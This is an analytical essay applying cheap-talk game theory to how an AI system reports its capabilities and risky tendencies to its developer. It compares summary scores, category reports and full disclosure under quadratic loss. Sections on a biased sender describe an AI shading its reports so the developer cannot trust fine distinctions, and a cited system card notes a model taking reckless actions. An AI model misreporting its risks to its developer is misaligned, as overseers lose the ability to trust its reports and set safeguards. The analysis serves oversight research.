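# Can an AI system's single summary score match full disclosure when it shares its developer's preferences?

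## The reporting problem as a game

In game theory, a sender-receiver game models one party informing another. The sender knows something relevant to a decision, and the receiver makes that decision based only on the sender's report. Economists have used these games since the early 1980s to study many kinds of advice, from a manager briefing a chief executive to a job applicant describing herself to an employer. The same structure fits an AI system that reports its capabilities and risky tendencies to its developer, who then decides how tightly to restrict it.

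An AI system could report everything to its developer item by item, or it could report a single number, much as a credit score summarises a borrower's history. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) starts from the observation that people in organisations have to talk in summaries, because a chief executive can't learn every local fact a manager knows. Here, the system and its developer want exactly the same outcome, so neither has a motive to mislead the other. The question is whether the developer then does as well with the number as with the full list.

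### Two quantities, two safeguards

Suppose an AI system knows its skill at cyberattack, θ1, and its tendency to act without being asked, θ2. The pair θ = (θ1, θ2) is the *state*. With n quantities, the state is (θ1, ..., θn). "Knows" means only that the system's report can vary with the true values. The game assumes that the system has this access to itself, but whether real systems do is an empirical question.

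The developer sets one safeguard for each quantity: a1, how strictly to block requests that could serve an attack, and a2, how many of the system's steps need a person's approval. This pair is the *action*. For simplicity, each safeguard uses the same scale as its quantity, so the right setting is a1 = θ1 and a2 = θ2. A looser setting risks harm, and a tighter one needlessly limits the system's usefulness.

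The example is stylised but plausible. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a release announcement from a leading AI developer, covers two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic chose a1 when it gave Fable strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and opened it to all users, while requiring organisations to apply for access to Mythos. The company also assesses the two quantities separately. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for the preceding versions, it rated their overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released, and separately judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low rather than very low". Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, which is close to what θ2 is meant to capture. The company learned these things largely by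 testing the models from outside. In the game, by contrast, the developer has only general expectations and the system's own report.

What remains is to say how bad a wrong setting is. The usual choice is *quadratic loss*, a cost that grows with the square of the gap between action and state:

loss = (a1 − θ1)² + (a2 − θ2)²

A safeguard that misses by 1 produces a loss of 1, and one that misses by 3 produces a loss of 9. If errors in one dimension matter more than errors in the other, each squared error is multiplied by a weight, w1 or w2. These weights are a party's *priorities*, and for now both are 1.

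*Shared preferences* means that the system and the developer bear this same loss. They have the same ideal action in every state and the same priorities, meaning that they agree on which of two imperfect actions is less bad. Lipnowski and Ravid study pairs that agree on the ideal action but have different priorities, so those pairs do not have shared preferences in this sense.

### The rules of the exchange

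Chance first draws the state from the prior, a distribution that both the sender and the receiver know. Only the sender sees the state. The sender then picks a message, and the receiver sees it and picks an action. The compact definition in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) has payoffs that depend only on the state and the action, not on the message.

That last feature makes the exchange *cheap talk*, in which sending a report has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, the report binds nobody, and the receiver cannot verify it. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), distinguishes cheap talk from three related models. The model would be persuasion if the sender could fix its reporting rule in advance, delegation if the receiver could fix its response in advance, and hard evidence if the available messages depended on the state, as when a party can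 show documents that it could possess only in that state. If a developer can check an AI system's report against internal records, the hard-evidence model applies at least partly, and the developer's position is stronger than the analysis below assumes.

Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but it affects them through the listener's response. A misinformed listener makes a mistake, and if the speaker suffers from the mistake too, the speaker has a reason to inform the listener properly. Some people infer from the name that cheap talk must be worthless, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a verbal confusion.

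Game theorists predict what the two sides will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a reporting rule and a reading rule that are each the best reply to the other. The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) split this definition into three conditions.

- In every state, the sender's message is the one that leads to the best action for the sender, given how the receiver reads messages.
- After every message, the receiver's action is the best one given what the receiver now believes about the state.
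- Those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the prior and the sender's actual reporting rule. The receiver can't believe whatever is convenient.

### What the developer does with a report

Take one dimension and suppose the developer has received some report m. Several values of θ may be consistent with it. Let μ be their average, weighted by how likely each is given the report. This is the conditional mean, E[θ | m]. For any safeguard a that the developer might choose, the expected loss is

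E[(a − θ)² | m] = (a − μ)² + Var(θ | m)

This follows from writing a − θ as (a − μ) + (μ − θ) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(a − μ)(μ − θ), averages to zero because θ averages to μ. That leaves (a − μ)², which the developer can bring to zero by choosing a = μ, and the average of (μ − θ)², which is the variance of θ among the states consistent with the report. The choice of safeguard doesn't affect this variance.

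So the developer's best action is the average of the states consistent with the report, and the loss that remains is the variance the report leaves unexplained. Averaging over all the reports the system might send, and adding up the two dimensions, gives

expected loss = E[Var(θ1 | m)] + E[Var(θ2 | m)]

Wolitzky derives the one-dimensional version. With unequal priorities, the weights w1 and w2 multiply the two terms. This changes the loss from the remaining uncertainty but does not change the developer's best action.

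A small case makes this concrete. Let each quantity be either 2 or 8, with equal chances and independently of the other, so that there are four equally likely states. Each quantity then has mean 5 and variance 9. If the developer reads each report correctly, these are the results:

| What the system reports | Safeguards the developer sets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 5) | 18 |
| θ1 only | (2, 5) or (8, 5) | 9 |
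| The total, θ1 + θ2 | (2, 2), (5, 5) or (8, 8) | 9 |
| Both quantities | (θ1, θ2) | 0 |

The row for the total shows an average loss of 9. A total of 4 can only come from (2, 2), and a total of 16 only from (8, 8), so in those cases the developer gets both safeguards right. A total of 10 could come from a skilled attacker that waits for instructions, (8, 2), or from a poor one that doesn't, (2, 8). The developer then chooses the average of the two, (5, 5), which is wrong by 3 in both dimensions whichever state is the true one, for a loss of 18. This happens half the time, so the loss averages 9. Reporting θ1 alone has the same average, but the loss is 9 every time.

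A report that condenses the state into one number like this is a *summary score*. *Full disclosure* is any report from which the receiver learns the whole state, as in the last row. It leaves no variance unexplained, so its loss is zero. No report can do better, because a sum of squares is never negative, so full disclosure is the benchmark for every score.

Quadratic loss treats a safeguard that is too loose by 3 as exactly as bad as one that is too tight by 3, which is a questionable description of cyberattack risk. A developer who feared the loose error more would set the safeguard above the conditional mean, and the variance formula would no longer hold. Full disclosure would still give zero loss, because that result only requires the penalty to be zero when the safeguard fits.

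### Full disclosure and babbling

If the system shares the developer's preferences and has a rich enough language, full disclosure is an equilibrium. Suppose the system reports both quantities truthfully and the developer sets the safeguards to match. The developer has no reason to deviate, since matching gives a loss of zero. The system has no reason to deviate either. In state (8, 2), for example, a truthful report leads to safeguards of (8, 2) and a loss of zero. Claiming (2, 2) would leave the cyber safeguard too loose by 6, for a loss of 36 that the system shares with the developer. The same reasoning applies in every state. Wolitzky gives a general test, which parties with common interests always pass: full disclosure is an equilibrium when the sender never prefers the action that the receiver would take in a different state.

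Farrell and Rabin give a more everyday example. A company, Rayco, has one demanding job and one undemanding job, and wants to put Sally in whichever suits her ability, which only she knows. Sally wants the same. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco; if it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. A mismatch is worth nothing to either. So Sally tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her, without diplomas or guarantees. Their payoffs aren't equal, only ranked the same way in each state, so honesty here doesn't require fully shared preferences. But if Sally wanted the better-paid demanding job whatever her ability, she would say "high" either way, and Rayco would learn nothing from her answer.

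"Rich enough" means that there is a separate message for each state. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* guarantees this by assuming more messages than states. Lipnowski and Ravid instead count the real numbers in each message. They find that communication is perfect when the message has as many numbers as the state has dimensions, which is two in the running example.

Truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium. Suppose the developer ignores the system's report and sets both safeguards from the prior, at (5, 5). Then every message leads to the same result, so the system may as well send noise. If it does, the developer is right to ignore it, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This is called a *babbling* equilibrium, and one exists in every cheap-talk game, however closely the parties' interests agree. The expected loss is the sum of the two quantities'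 prior variances, 9 + 9 = 18, shown in the first row of the table. *Comparative Cheap Talk* calculates the loss in the same way for games with several issues.

Sally and Rayco can babble too. Rayco initially thinks high and low ability are equally likely, so without information its best move is always to offer the undemanding job. Its average payoff is then 1.5, compared with 2 under honest talk, and Sally's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium "absurd" for two people who speak the same language, and they are surely right about Sally. It is less clear that people would share an understanding of what a newly invented score means.

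Other equilibria lie between these extremes. For example, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper of this literature, showed that a sender whose ideal action differs from the receiver's will report only which of several ranges the state falls in. At least under quadratic loss with shared preferences, both parties agree on which equilibrium is best, because both want to minimize unexplained variance.

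### What a single number puts in doubt

A system that shares its developer's preferences can therefore achieve a loss of zero when it can send two numbers. Limiting the message to one number raises three problems, and a score can have any one of them without the other two.

One question is whether a single number can carry the information the developer needs. In the four-state case, the total fails but another score works. The score 2θ1 + θ2 takes the values 6, 12, 18 and 24 in the four states, so a developer who knows the formula can recover both quantities. Whether a single score is enough in other cases depends on which states are possible and how the quantities vary together, not on incentives.

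Even after the two sides agree on a formula, the system may have an incentive to depart from it. The best formula has the lowest average loss over all states, but the system chooses its message after seeing the actual state, and may then prefer one that the formula doesn't prescribe. This can happen with a score even when the two sides have identical payoffs, but not under full disclosure, where the agreed report brings the loss to zero in every state. Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) find in *Simple Communication* that the two sides may then end up worse off than if the sender had been bound to the formula.

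The developer also has to interpret the score, because nothing in the game gives a message a meaning in advance. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that Rayco understands the code. A risk score's meaning is just as arbitrary, and the developer can misread it. Suppose the system reports the total, so that 16 means high on both quantities, but the developer takes a high score to mean a safe system. In the state (8, 8), the developer then sets both safeguards to 2. The loss is 72, four times what it would be if the developer ignored the report.

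## Reports that name only a category

Many reports are coarser than a numerical score. A credit rating agency knows a great deal about a company but publishes one grade from a short list. Anthropic also chose from a list when it judged a risk to be "low rather than very low". A report like this uses a *partition*, which is a division of the possible states into cells, and names only the cell that contains the true state.

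A report can be coarse for two different reasons. The sender may want a different action than the receiver does, which gives the receiver reason to doubt anything very precise. Or the sender may want exactly what the receiver wants but have too few words to be more precise. A larger vocabulary helps only in the second case, so a developer who gets vague reports would want to know which case applies.

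### A sender who wants a higher action

In the uniform-quadratic case, which Crawford and Sobel introduced and theorists still use, the state is a single quantity θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer's loss is (a − θ)², as before, but the system's loss is now (a − θ − b)². The system's ideal safeguard is therefore always b higher than the developer's, as it might be for an overcautious system.

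Even a small b rules out exact reports. Suppose b = 0.04 and the developer believes every report. In state 0.50 the system wants a safeguard of 0.54, so it reports 0.54. If the developer expects this and subtracts 0.04 from every report, the system does better by reporting 0.58. Whatever fixed amount the developer subtracts, the system gains by adding slightly more than that.

Reports that name only a category can stay truthful, because they leave no room for a small exaggeration. If the developer understands only "low" and "high", a system that wants slightly more than the low action may find the high one far too high, and so prefer to report "low" truthfully.

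How long the intervals must be follows from the states on their boundaries. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. Since all states are equally likely, the developer's best action for each interval is its midpoint, which gives t − ℓ/2 for the lower interval and t + ℓ′/2 for the upper one. In state t the system must be indifferent between these two actions. If it weren't, it would name the wrong interval in states just to one side of t. So its ideal action, t + b, lies exactly halfway between them:

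t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, and therefore ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is longer than the last by 4b. With N intervals, the lengths add up to Nℓ1 + 2N(N − 1)b, where ℓ1 is the length of the lowest, and this total has to equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

which caps the number of categories, however many words the language has.

The developer's loss takes one more step. A state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and its variance there is ℓ²/12, so the interval contributes ℓ³/12. The j-th interval has length 1/N + 2b(2j − N − 1), which means that the lengths lie symmetrically around 1/N. When we cube them and add them up, the odd powers of the deviations cancel, and what remains is

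loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

N equal intervals would cost 1/(12N²). The rest is the price of making them unequal.

With b = 0.04, at most four intervals are possible, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.04 = 0.96 is below 1 and 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.04 = 1.6 is above it.

| Interval | Length | Developer's safeguard | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.0004 |
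| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 0.0030 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 0.0098 |

The total is 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 when there is no report. The boundary falls at 0.51 because the system would like 0.55 there, which is 0.205 away from both 0.345 and 0.755.

Almost three quarters of the loss comes from the top interval. A system that wants stronger safeguards than its developer does has a motive to claim a high state, so the developer can put little faith in fine distinctions among high reports. A very low report runs against the system's interest, so the developer can treat it as nearly exact. If the system wanted looser safeguards than its developer, b would be negative and the pattern would reverse, with precise reports of high risk and vague reports of safety.

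### What conflict costs

When b = 0.04, an equilibrium can have at most four intervals, but equilibria with one, two or three also exist. The developer's expected losses in those three are 0.0833, 0.0224 and 0.0135, so most of the benefit comes from going from one interval to two, and the fourth interval adds almost nothing. The developer's errors average out to zero within each interval, so the system's expected loss is always the developer's plus b², as *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) also notes. Anything that lowers one loss therefore lowers the other, and before the system observes the state, both sides prefer the finest of these partitions.

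Both would be still better off with full disclosure. The developer's loss would be zero, and the system's would be b², or 0.0016, compared with its loss of 0.0148 under the four intervals. The system would therefore commit in advance to exact honesty if it could, but it can't, because once it knows the state it has an incentive to shade the report, and the developer knows that. The developer would also do better to let the system set the safeguard itself than to rely on its reports, since the system would choose θ + b and the developer would lose only 0.0016. That comparison assumes that the developer knows b and that b is small and constant, which is a risky assumption about an AI system whose preferences are in doubt.

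Crawford and Sobel's result holds under much more general assumptions about preferences than these. Their proof that partition equilibria exist contained mistakes that went uncorrected in the journal for nearly forty years. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct proof. The theorem was right, and the uniform-quadratic case doesn't depend on the corrected proof because the arithmetic above can be checked directly.

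As b shrinks, the cap on the number of intervals rises. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who use these partitions as a benchmark for testing language models, list the exact values:

| b | Most intervals possible | Developer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |

At b = 0.25 or above, even two intervals are too many, so the report carries no information. When b is small, the largest possible N is roughly 1/√(2b). Each of the two terms in the loss is then about b/6, for a total of about b/3. As b approaches zero, so does the loss, and disclosure becomes full in the limit. At b = 0, N has no upper bound.

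A slight disagreement therefore causes only a small loss from vague reports. But that loss shrinks only in proportion to b, while the loss from letting the system decide, b², shrinks much faster. At b = 0.01, the developer loses about 33 times as much through vague reports as it would by letting the system decide.

Because the number of categories a report can support changes in jumps, more informative feedback can lead to worse-informed decisions. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, study a firm that assesses an employee's potential and tells both the employee and the manager the result. A good assessment makes the employee keener on ambitious projects than the manager is, which widens the conflict between them. The employee's later reports about a project may then support fewer categories. Kishishita and Tsujita find that full feedback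 is still best when the conflict is small enough or large enough, and that withholding some of it can help in between.

Adding noise to a biased sender's messages can reduce the loss. Blume and colleagues consider b = 0.1, where the best partition has two intervals, with a cut at 0.3, and a loss of about 0.0308. They then let one message in 126 get replaced at random. Three intervals become possible, with cuts at 0.04 and 0.32, and the loss falls to 0.0300 despite the errors. A sender in the lowest interval picks at random from almost all the available messages, so nearly every replaced message looks like a report of that interval. The receiver allows for this and responds to such a report with an action of 0.1 instead of the interval's midpoint, 0.02. The higher action suits the biased sender, who no longer has to exaggerate to get it. The gain is under 3 percent, and parties with shared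 preferences don't need the noise, because they can already believe each other's exact reports.

### Few words and the same goals

Now let b be zero again but give the system only N words. It has no reason to deceive the developer, and still can't say exactly what it knows. A good system of categories then meets two conditions:

- In every state, the system names the category whose action is nearest to that state.
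- For each category, the developer chooses the average of the states in it.

Suppose there are two categories on the interval from 0 to 1, with a cut at K. Their averages are K/2 and (1 + K)/2. The cut must lie halfway between these averages, so K = 1/4 + K/2, which gives K = 1/2. With more categories, the boundary argument from the last part applies with b = 0, so neighbouring intervals have the same length, and therefore all N do. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, prove that this solution is unique except for which word names which interval.

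When preferences match, the loss with N categories is 1/(12N²). With four categories, the loss is 0.0052, compared with 0.0132 when preferences differ by b = 0.04. The entire difference arises because conflicting preferences make the categories uneven in length.

When the system shares the developer's preferences, doubling its vocabulary from four words to eight cuts the loss by a factor of four, to 0.0013. At b = 0.04, the developer could believe only four categories, even if the system had eight words or more.

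### Categories in several dimensions

Jäger and colleagues wanted to explain how a small vocabulary can describe a complicated world. A speaker perceives an object's shape, size, colour and temperature, but has only one word for it. They see the same problem in credit ratings. They assume that the speaker and listener have identical interests, that the state can have any number of dimensions, and that the list of words is fixed.

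The two conditions carry over to reports that name only a category. Each word has a *prototype*, the point that the receiver takes as its meaning, and the sender uses the word whose prototype is closest to the true state. The states described by the same word form a cell. The boundary between two neighboring cells is a line, or in higher dimensions a flat surface, equally far from both prototypes, so the cells have straight edges and no dents. Geometers call this pattern a Voronoi tessellation. A *Voronoi language* is such a tessellation in which every prototype is also the receiver's best estimate for its cell, which under quadratic loss is the cell's average.

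The Voronoi languages that use every word are exactly the strict equilibria of the game, meaning those in which each side has only one best reply. If a word went unused, the receiver could interpret it in any way without doing worse, so the best reply wouldn't be unique. The best possible language is always one of these equilibria, so once two parties with the same goals have adopted it, neither wants to depart from it.

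A worse language can also be an equilibrium. Let θ1 and θ2 be independent and each uniform between 0 and 1, so the state is a random point in a unit square, and allow only two words. One Voronoi language cuts the square down the middle by reporting whether θ1 is above 1/2, and its loss is 5/48 (about 0.104). Another cuts it along a diagonal, for instance by reporting whether θ1 + θ2 is above 1, and its loss is 1/9 (about 0.111). If the developer expects the diagonal report, the system can do no better than to give it, even though both would prefer the first language.

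On the square, the diagonal language is at least unstable. Jäger and colleagues model a population in which more successful languages spread, and a slight tilt in the diagonal grows until the language becomes a better one. But a population can also get stuck with a worse language. Suppose θ1 ranges over a length of 1 and θ2 over only 0.9. The better language splits the range of θ1 in half and has an average loss of about 0.088. The language that splits the range of θ2 in half has an average loss of about 0.100, but it is also stable because every small change makes it worse.

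The procedure they use to find languages on a computer is close to *k-means clustering*, a standard way to sort data into groups. It starts with arbitrary prototypes, assigns each of many random states to the nearest one, moves each prototype to the average of its states, and repeats. In the game, these steps correspond to the sender and the receiver taking turns to give their best replies. With three words on the square, the simulations moved away from two worse equilibria and settled on the best one, but this kind of procedure can also stop at a language that is only locally best.

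In simulations where some states were more likely than others, the categories were small where states were common and large where they were rare. This is efficient on average, but it's a concern for risk reporting because the rare states may matter most. Under these assumptions, categories fitted to ordinary AI systems would group the unusual ones into one broad category. A developer could correct for this by putting more weight on errors in dangerous states, which plain quadratic loss doesn't do.

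### Four quadrants against one exact average

Consider two possible reports, still using the unit square and equal weights. In the first, the system names the quadrant that contains the state, which shows whether each quantity is above or below one half. In the second, it gives the average of the two quantities, (θ1 + θ2)/2, to any number of decimal places.

After learning the quadrant, the developer sets the safeguards at its centre, for example (0.75, 0.25). Each quantity can still vary over a range of one half, so each has a variance of 1/48, and the total expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

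A developer who hears that the average is s sets both safeguards to s, because nothing in the report distinguishes one quantity from the other. Each safeguard is then wrong by half the difference between θ1 and θ2, and the loss is (θ1 − θ2)²/2. The difference between two independent uniform quantities has a variance of 1/6, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. This is twice the expected loss when the developer hears the pair of crude answers instead of the exact average.

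| What the system reports | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.167 |
| Whether the average is above one half | 0.111 |
| Whether θ1 is above one half | 0.104 |
| The exact average | 0.083 |
| θ1 exactly | 0.083 |
| The best three categories | 0.066 |
| The quadrant | 0.042 |
| Both quantities exactly | 0 |

The figure for three categories follows from the prototypes that Jäger and colleagues calculated. A report that names one of three well-chosen categories already does better than an average given to unlimited decimal places.

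A report is limited separately by how many dimensions it covers and by how finely it covers them. Telling the developer only whether the average is above one half reduces the loss from 0.167 to 0.111. Reporting the exact average reduces it only to 0.083, and still doesn't show which of the two quantities is larger. A developer who finds this kind of risk score too vague would do better to ask for a report on a second dimension than for more decimal places.

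Lipnowski and Ravid make the same distinction between their own work and research on finite vocabularies. In their model, each number in a message can be as precise as the sender likes, but the receiver's response can take only a limited number of independent directions. Both kinds of limit can also apply to a single score. Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) prove in *Credible Scores*, an early version of *Simple Communication*, that any equilibrium score in their setting is either linear or discrete.

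The more quantities a report covers, the more categories it needs. On a single quantity, four words reduce the loss to a sixteenth of what it is with no report, but on the square, which has two quantities, they reduce it only to a quarter. Dividing the range of each of ten quantities in half takes 1,024 categories. No one could use a risk scale with 1,024 grades, although the same report is quite readable as ten yes-or-no answers. Changing the shapes of the categories helps only a little. Jäger and colleagues find that, with a large vocabulary on a surface without edges, hexagonal cells reduce the loss by only about 4 percent compared with square ones.

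The quadrants' advantage also depends on the two quantities being independent. If θ1 and θ2 were always equal, the exact average would reveal both and the loss would be zero, while the quadrant report would still have a loss of 0.042.

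## When a single number is enough

A score matches full disclosure if and only if all states with the same score share a best action.

Full disclosure lets the developer take the best action in every state, while a score allows only one action for all the states that receive the same score. If those states share a best action, the developer can take it and lose nothing. Otherwise, any action the developer takes is worse than the best one in at least one of those states. Other states can't make up for this loss, because no action beats full disclosure in any state. The average loss is therefore higher than under full disclosure, unless the states where the developer doesn't take the best action have a combined probability of zero.

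A report that only recommends the best action always passes the test, because the test concerns what the developer should do, not how much the developer learns. *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) makes the same point about rules for trading goods, where a single message can cover all the cases in which the rule leads to the same choice.

Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, apply a similar test to data collection. For example, a city that wants the cheapest route for a subway line must decide where to survey the ground. If both ends of the line are in the north, costs far to the south are unlikely to matter. They define data as sufficient if some rule can turn them into the exact set of optimal decisions in every possible state. This is slightly stricter than the test above, because two states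 can share a best action even when one of them has a second, equally good action.

### A decision that depends on one quantity

Suppose the developer only decides who gets access to the system. An attack takes both skill and initiative, so let the expected harm from open release be h = θ1 × θ2, where θ1 is skill and θ2 is initiative, each between 0 and 10. The developer has three options, and the fixed penalties of 5 and 10 represent lost usefulness.

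| Option | Cost | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | h | h is below 6.25 |
| Approved organisations only | h/5 + 5 | h is between 6.25 and 25 |
| No release | 10 | h is above 25 |

A report of the expected harm, h, passes the test. The states (2, 8), (8, 2) and (4, 4) are quite different, but h is 16 in all of them and the right decision is the same. The total, θ1 + θ2, fails because it is 12 in both (6, 6) and (2, 10), which require different decisions. The developer should withhold the first system, where h is 36, and release the second, where h is 20, to approved organisations. Even a plausible score can fail if it doesn't combine the quantities in the way that the decision depends on them.

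If the only options were open release and no release, one bit showing whether h is above or below 10 would be enough. But the bit works only for that cutoff, while h itself can be used with any cutoff. If the developer later decided that withholding a system meant a loss of 15, the cutoff would rise to 15, and the old bit couldn't distinguish a system with h = 12 from one with h = 40.

A single number can also be enough in forecasting. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) study a forecaster who knows d features of a case and must predict its outcome before learning how errors will be penalised. For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster needs only one weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability. Under every penalty in a broad family, this does at least as well as the best weighted sum of limited size chosen for that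 penalty. With K possible outcomes, the forecaster may need as many as K − 1 sums, or d if that is smaller, and using fewer can cause avoidable losses. These results use the best linear rule as the standard, which is usually lower than full disclosure, so one sum may still miss useful information in the features.

Bennouna and colleagues also show how many linear scores a decision needs, where each score is a weighted sum of the unknown costs. They prove that a set of scores is sufficient exactly when, together with what the decision-maker already knows, it covers all the differences between options that might turn out to be optimal. With two options there is only one difference, so one score is enough, however many quantities affect the costs. Three options whose costs vary freely need two scores. One score is enough for the three options in the table only because the developer knows that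 all their costs depend on h.

### Quantities that move together

One number is also enough if each quantity determines all the others. If θ2 always equals θ1, or its square, then a developer who knows either one knows the whole state. The number is then as useful as full disclosure for every decision, because it gives the developer the same information. The possible states lie on a curve, and the report gives a position along it.

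The sum of the two quantities can reveal less than either one alone. Suppose more capable systems act on their own less often, so that θ2 = 10 − θ1. Reporting either quantity is then full disclosure, but the total is 10 for every system, so the developer learns nothing from it. Each quantity is enough on its own only if it determines the other. If θ2 were highest for systems of middling capability, θ1 would still determine θ2, but a low θ2 could belong to a very weak or a very strong system.

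A single number is enough only if θ1 and θ2 match perfectly. If θ2 equals θ1 plus a small independent variation, a developer who is told θ1 is still uncertain about θ2, with variance equal to that of the added variation. Whether the quantities that matter in real AI systems match this closely is an empirical question.

### Several safeguards

When the developer sets a safeguard for each of two quantities that vary independently, the best pair of safeguards under quadratic loss is the state itself, so no two states share a best action. A score then passes the test only if it is different in every state. A finite list of grades fails because it can't separate infinitely many states.

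Averages, weighted sums, products and "the worse of the two" fail for another reason. They are all continuous, so a small enough change in the state causes only a small change in the score. A circle of diameter 1 fits inside the unit square, where both quantities run from 0 to 1. For two states at opposite ends of a diameter, we can subtract one score from the other. As the diameter turns through half a circle, the two states change places, so the difference ends with the opposite sign. Because the difference changes continuously, it must be zero at some angle, and there the two opposite states have the same score.

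Every continuous score on the square therefore gives the same value to some pair of states a distance of 1 apart, so it cannot be one-to-one. The developer sets the same safeguards for both states, and those safeguards miss at least one of them by 1/2 or more, for a loss of at least 0.25 in that state. The same is true with more than two independent quantities, because holding all but two fixed leaves a square.

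### When the next decision needs something else

A score that is perfect for one decision may be poor for the next. Suppose the system reports h = 16 and the developer correctly releases it to approved organisations. The developer must then set the two safeguards. If the state is equally likely to be (2, 8) or (8, 2), the developer is in the same position as with a total of 10 in the four-state case, and the loss is again 18.

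In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell gave a general way to compare sources of information. He called one source more informative than another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem. His theorem says that this is true exactly when someone who has the first source can reproduce the second by processing the first source's output, adding random noise if necessary. Economists call this processing *garbling*. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) states the theorem in a modern form.

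A developer who has the full list can calculate any score from it, so the list is at least as good as the score for every decision. But the developer can't recover (2, 8) from h = 16 alone. The list is therefore not a garbling of the score, and by Blackwell's theorem there is some decision for which the score is strictly worse. The theorem's proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows how to find such a decision by constructing payoffs for which the missing information is useful.

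*Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's comparison often can't rank two sources of information, and this applies to scores too. On the unit square, θ1 and the exact average do equally well when the developer sets two safeguards. If the developer sets only the cyber safeguard, the loss is zero with θ1 and 0.042 with the average. If the developer sets one overall safeguard to match the average, the loss is 0.021 with θ1 and zero with the average. Neither score is more informative in Blackwell's sense, so the choice between them depends on the developer's decision.

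Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, also introduced weaker comparisons, which consider only decisions with a fixed number of options. Bennouna and colleagues go further by considering a single task, arguing that nobody collecting data faces every possible decision. If a developer knows all the coming decisions, the simplest approach is to treat them as one combined decision and apply the test to that. In the example, the developer must choose the type of access and then two safeguards for any system it releases. All states with h above 25 can share the report "do not release", because the safeguards no longer matter, but the report must include both numbers for every other state.

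### Two numbers written as one

Combining two numbers into one seems to get around all this, because a real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode two real numbers. To report the state (0.37, 0.82), the system alternates the digits and sends 0.3872. A developer who knows the rule takes the first and third digits for θ1 and the second and fourth for θ2, and then sets both safeguards exactly.

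Georg Cantor described this method in a letter to Richard Dedekind in 1877, while trying to prove that a square has no more points than a line. Dedekind replied within two days that some numbers, such as 0.120101..., corresponded to no point of the square under Cantor's conventions (Gouvêa, 2011, *Was Cantor Surprised?*). That was a gap in Cantor's proof, since he wanted to match every point on the line with one in the square. The gap is harmless in a report because it only means that some scores never occur.

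The interleaved number passes the sufficiency test for any decision, but it is full disclosure in code, because the developer learns the whole state. It also condenses nothing, since 0.3872 contains all four digits of the two original numbers. The developer can't use it as a score without decoding it. For example, the state (0.40, 0.10) becomes 0.4100, which is higher than 0.3872 even though its two quantities add up to 0.50 instead of 1.19. Tierney objects that such messages reduce the number of variables only by making the rule for writing them endlessly complicated.

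This code is discontinuous, as the circle argument requires. With θ2 at 0.82, raising θ1 from 0.49 to 0.50 moves the score from 0.4892 to 0.5802. A small error in the score can cause an even larger change in the values it stands for. A score of 0.4999 stands for (0.49, 0.99), while 0.5000 stands for (0.50, 0.00), so an error of 0.0001 can turn a system that almost always acts on its own into one that never does.

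The effect of shortening the number depends on the method. If the system truncates 0.3872 to 0.38, the developer still knows that θ1 is between 0.3 and 0.4 and that θ2 is between 0.8 and 0.9. Truncating to two digits divides the square into 100 small squares and leaves an expected loss of 0.0017, a fiftieth of what the exact average leaves. Ordinary rounding can badly mislead the developer. The state (0.47, 0.92) becomes 0.4972, which rounds to 0.50, and the developer concludes that θ2 is below 0.1.

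Random noise does similar damage. If each score is typically off by 0.01 and the developer decodes it literally, the expected loss is between 0.07 and 0.08, so almost all the advantage over the average disappears.

### A spiral through the square

Engineers have a code that works much better when there is noise. To send two measurements over a channel that carries one signal, they drew a long spiral through the plane of possible states. The sender finds the point on the spiral nearest to the true state and sends that point's position along the curve. The receiver finds the point at that position and reads off both coordinates.

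*Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications* (Floor and Ramstad, 2009) develops a general theory of such codes. The mappings are named after Claude Shannon and Vladimir Kotel'nikov, who proposed such curves in the late 1940s for the opposite task of sending one number as two, according to *Multi-Rate Control over AWGN Channels via Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2016).

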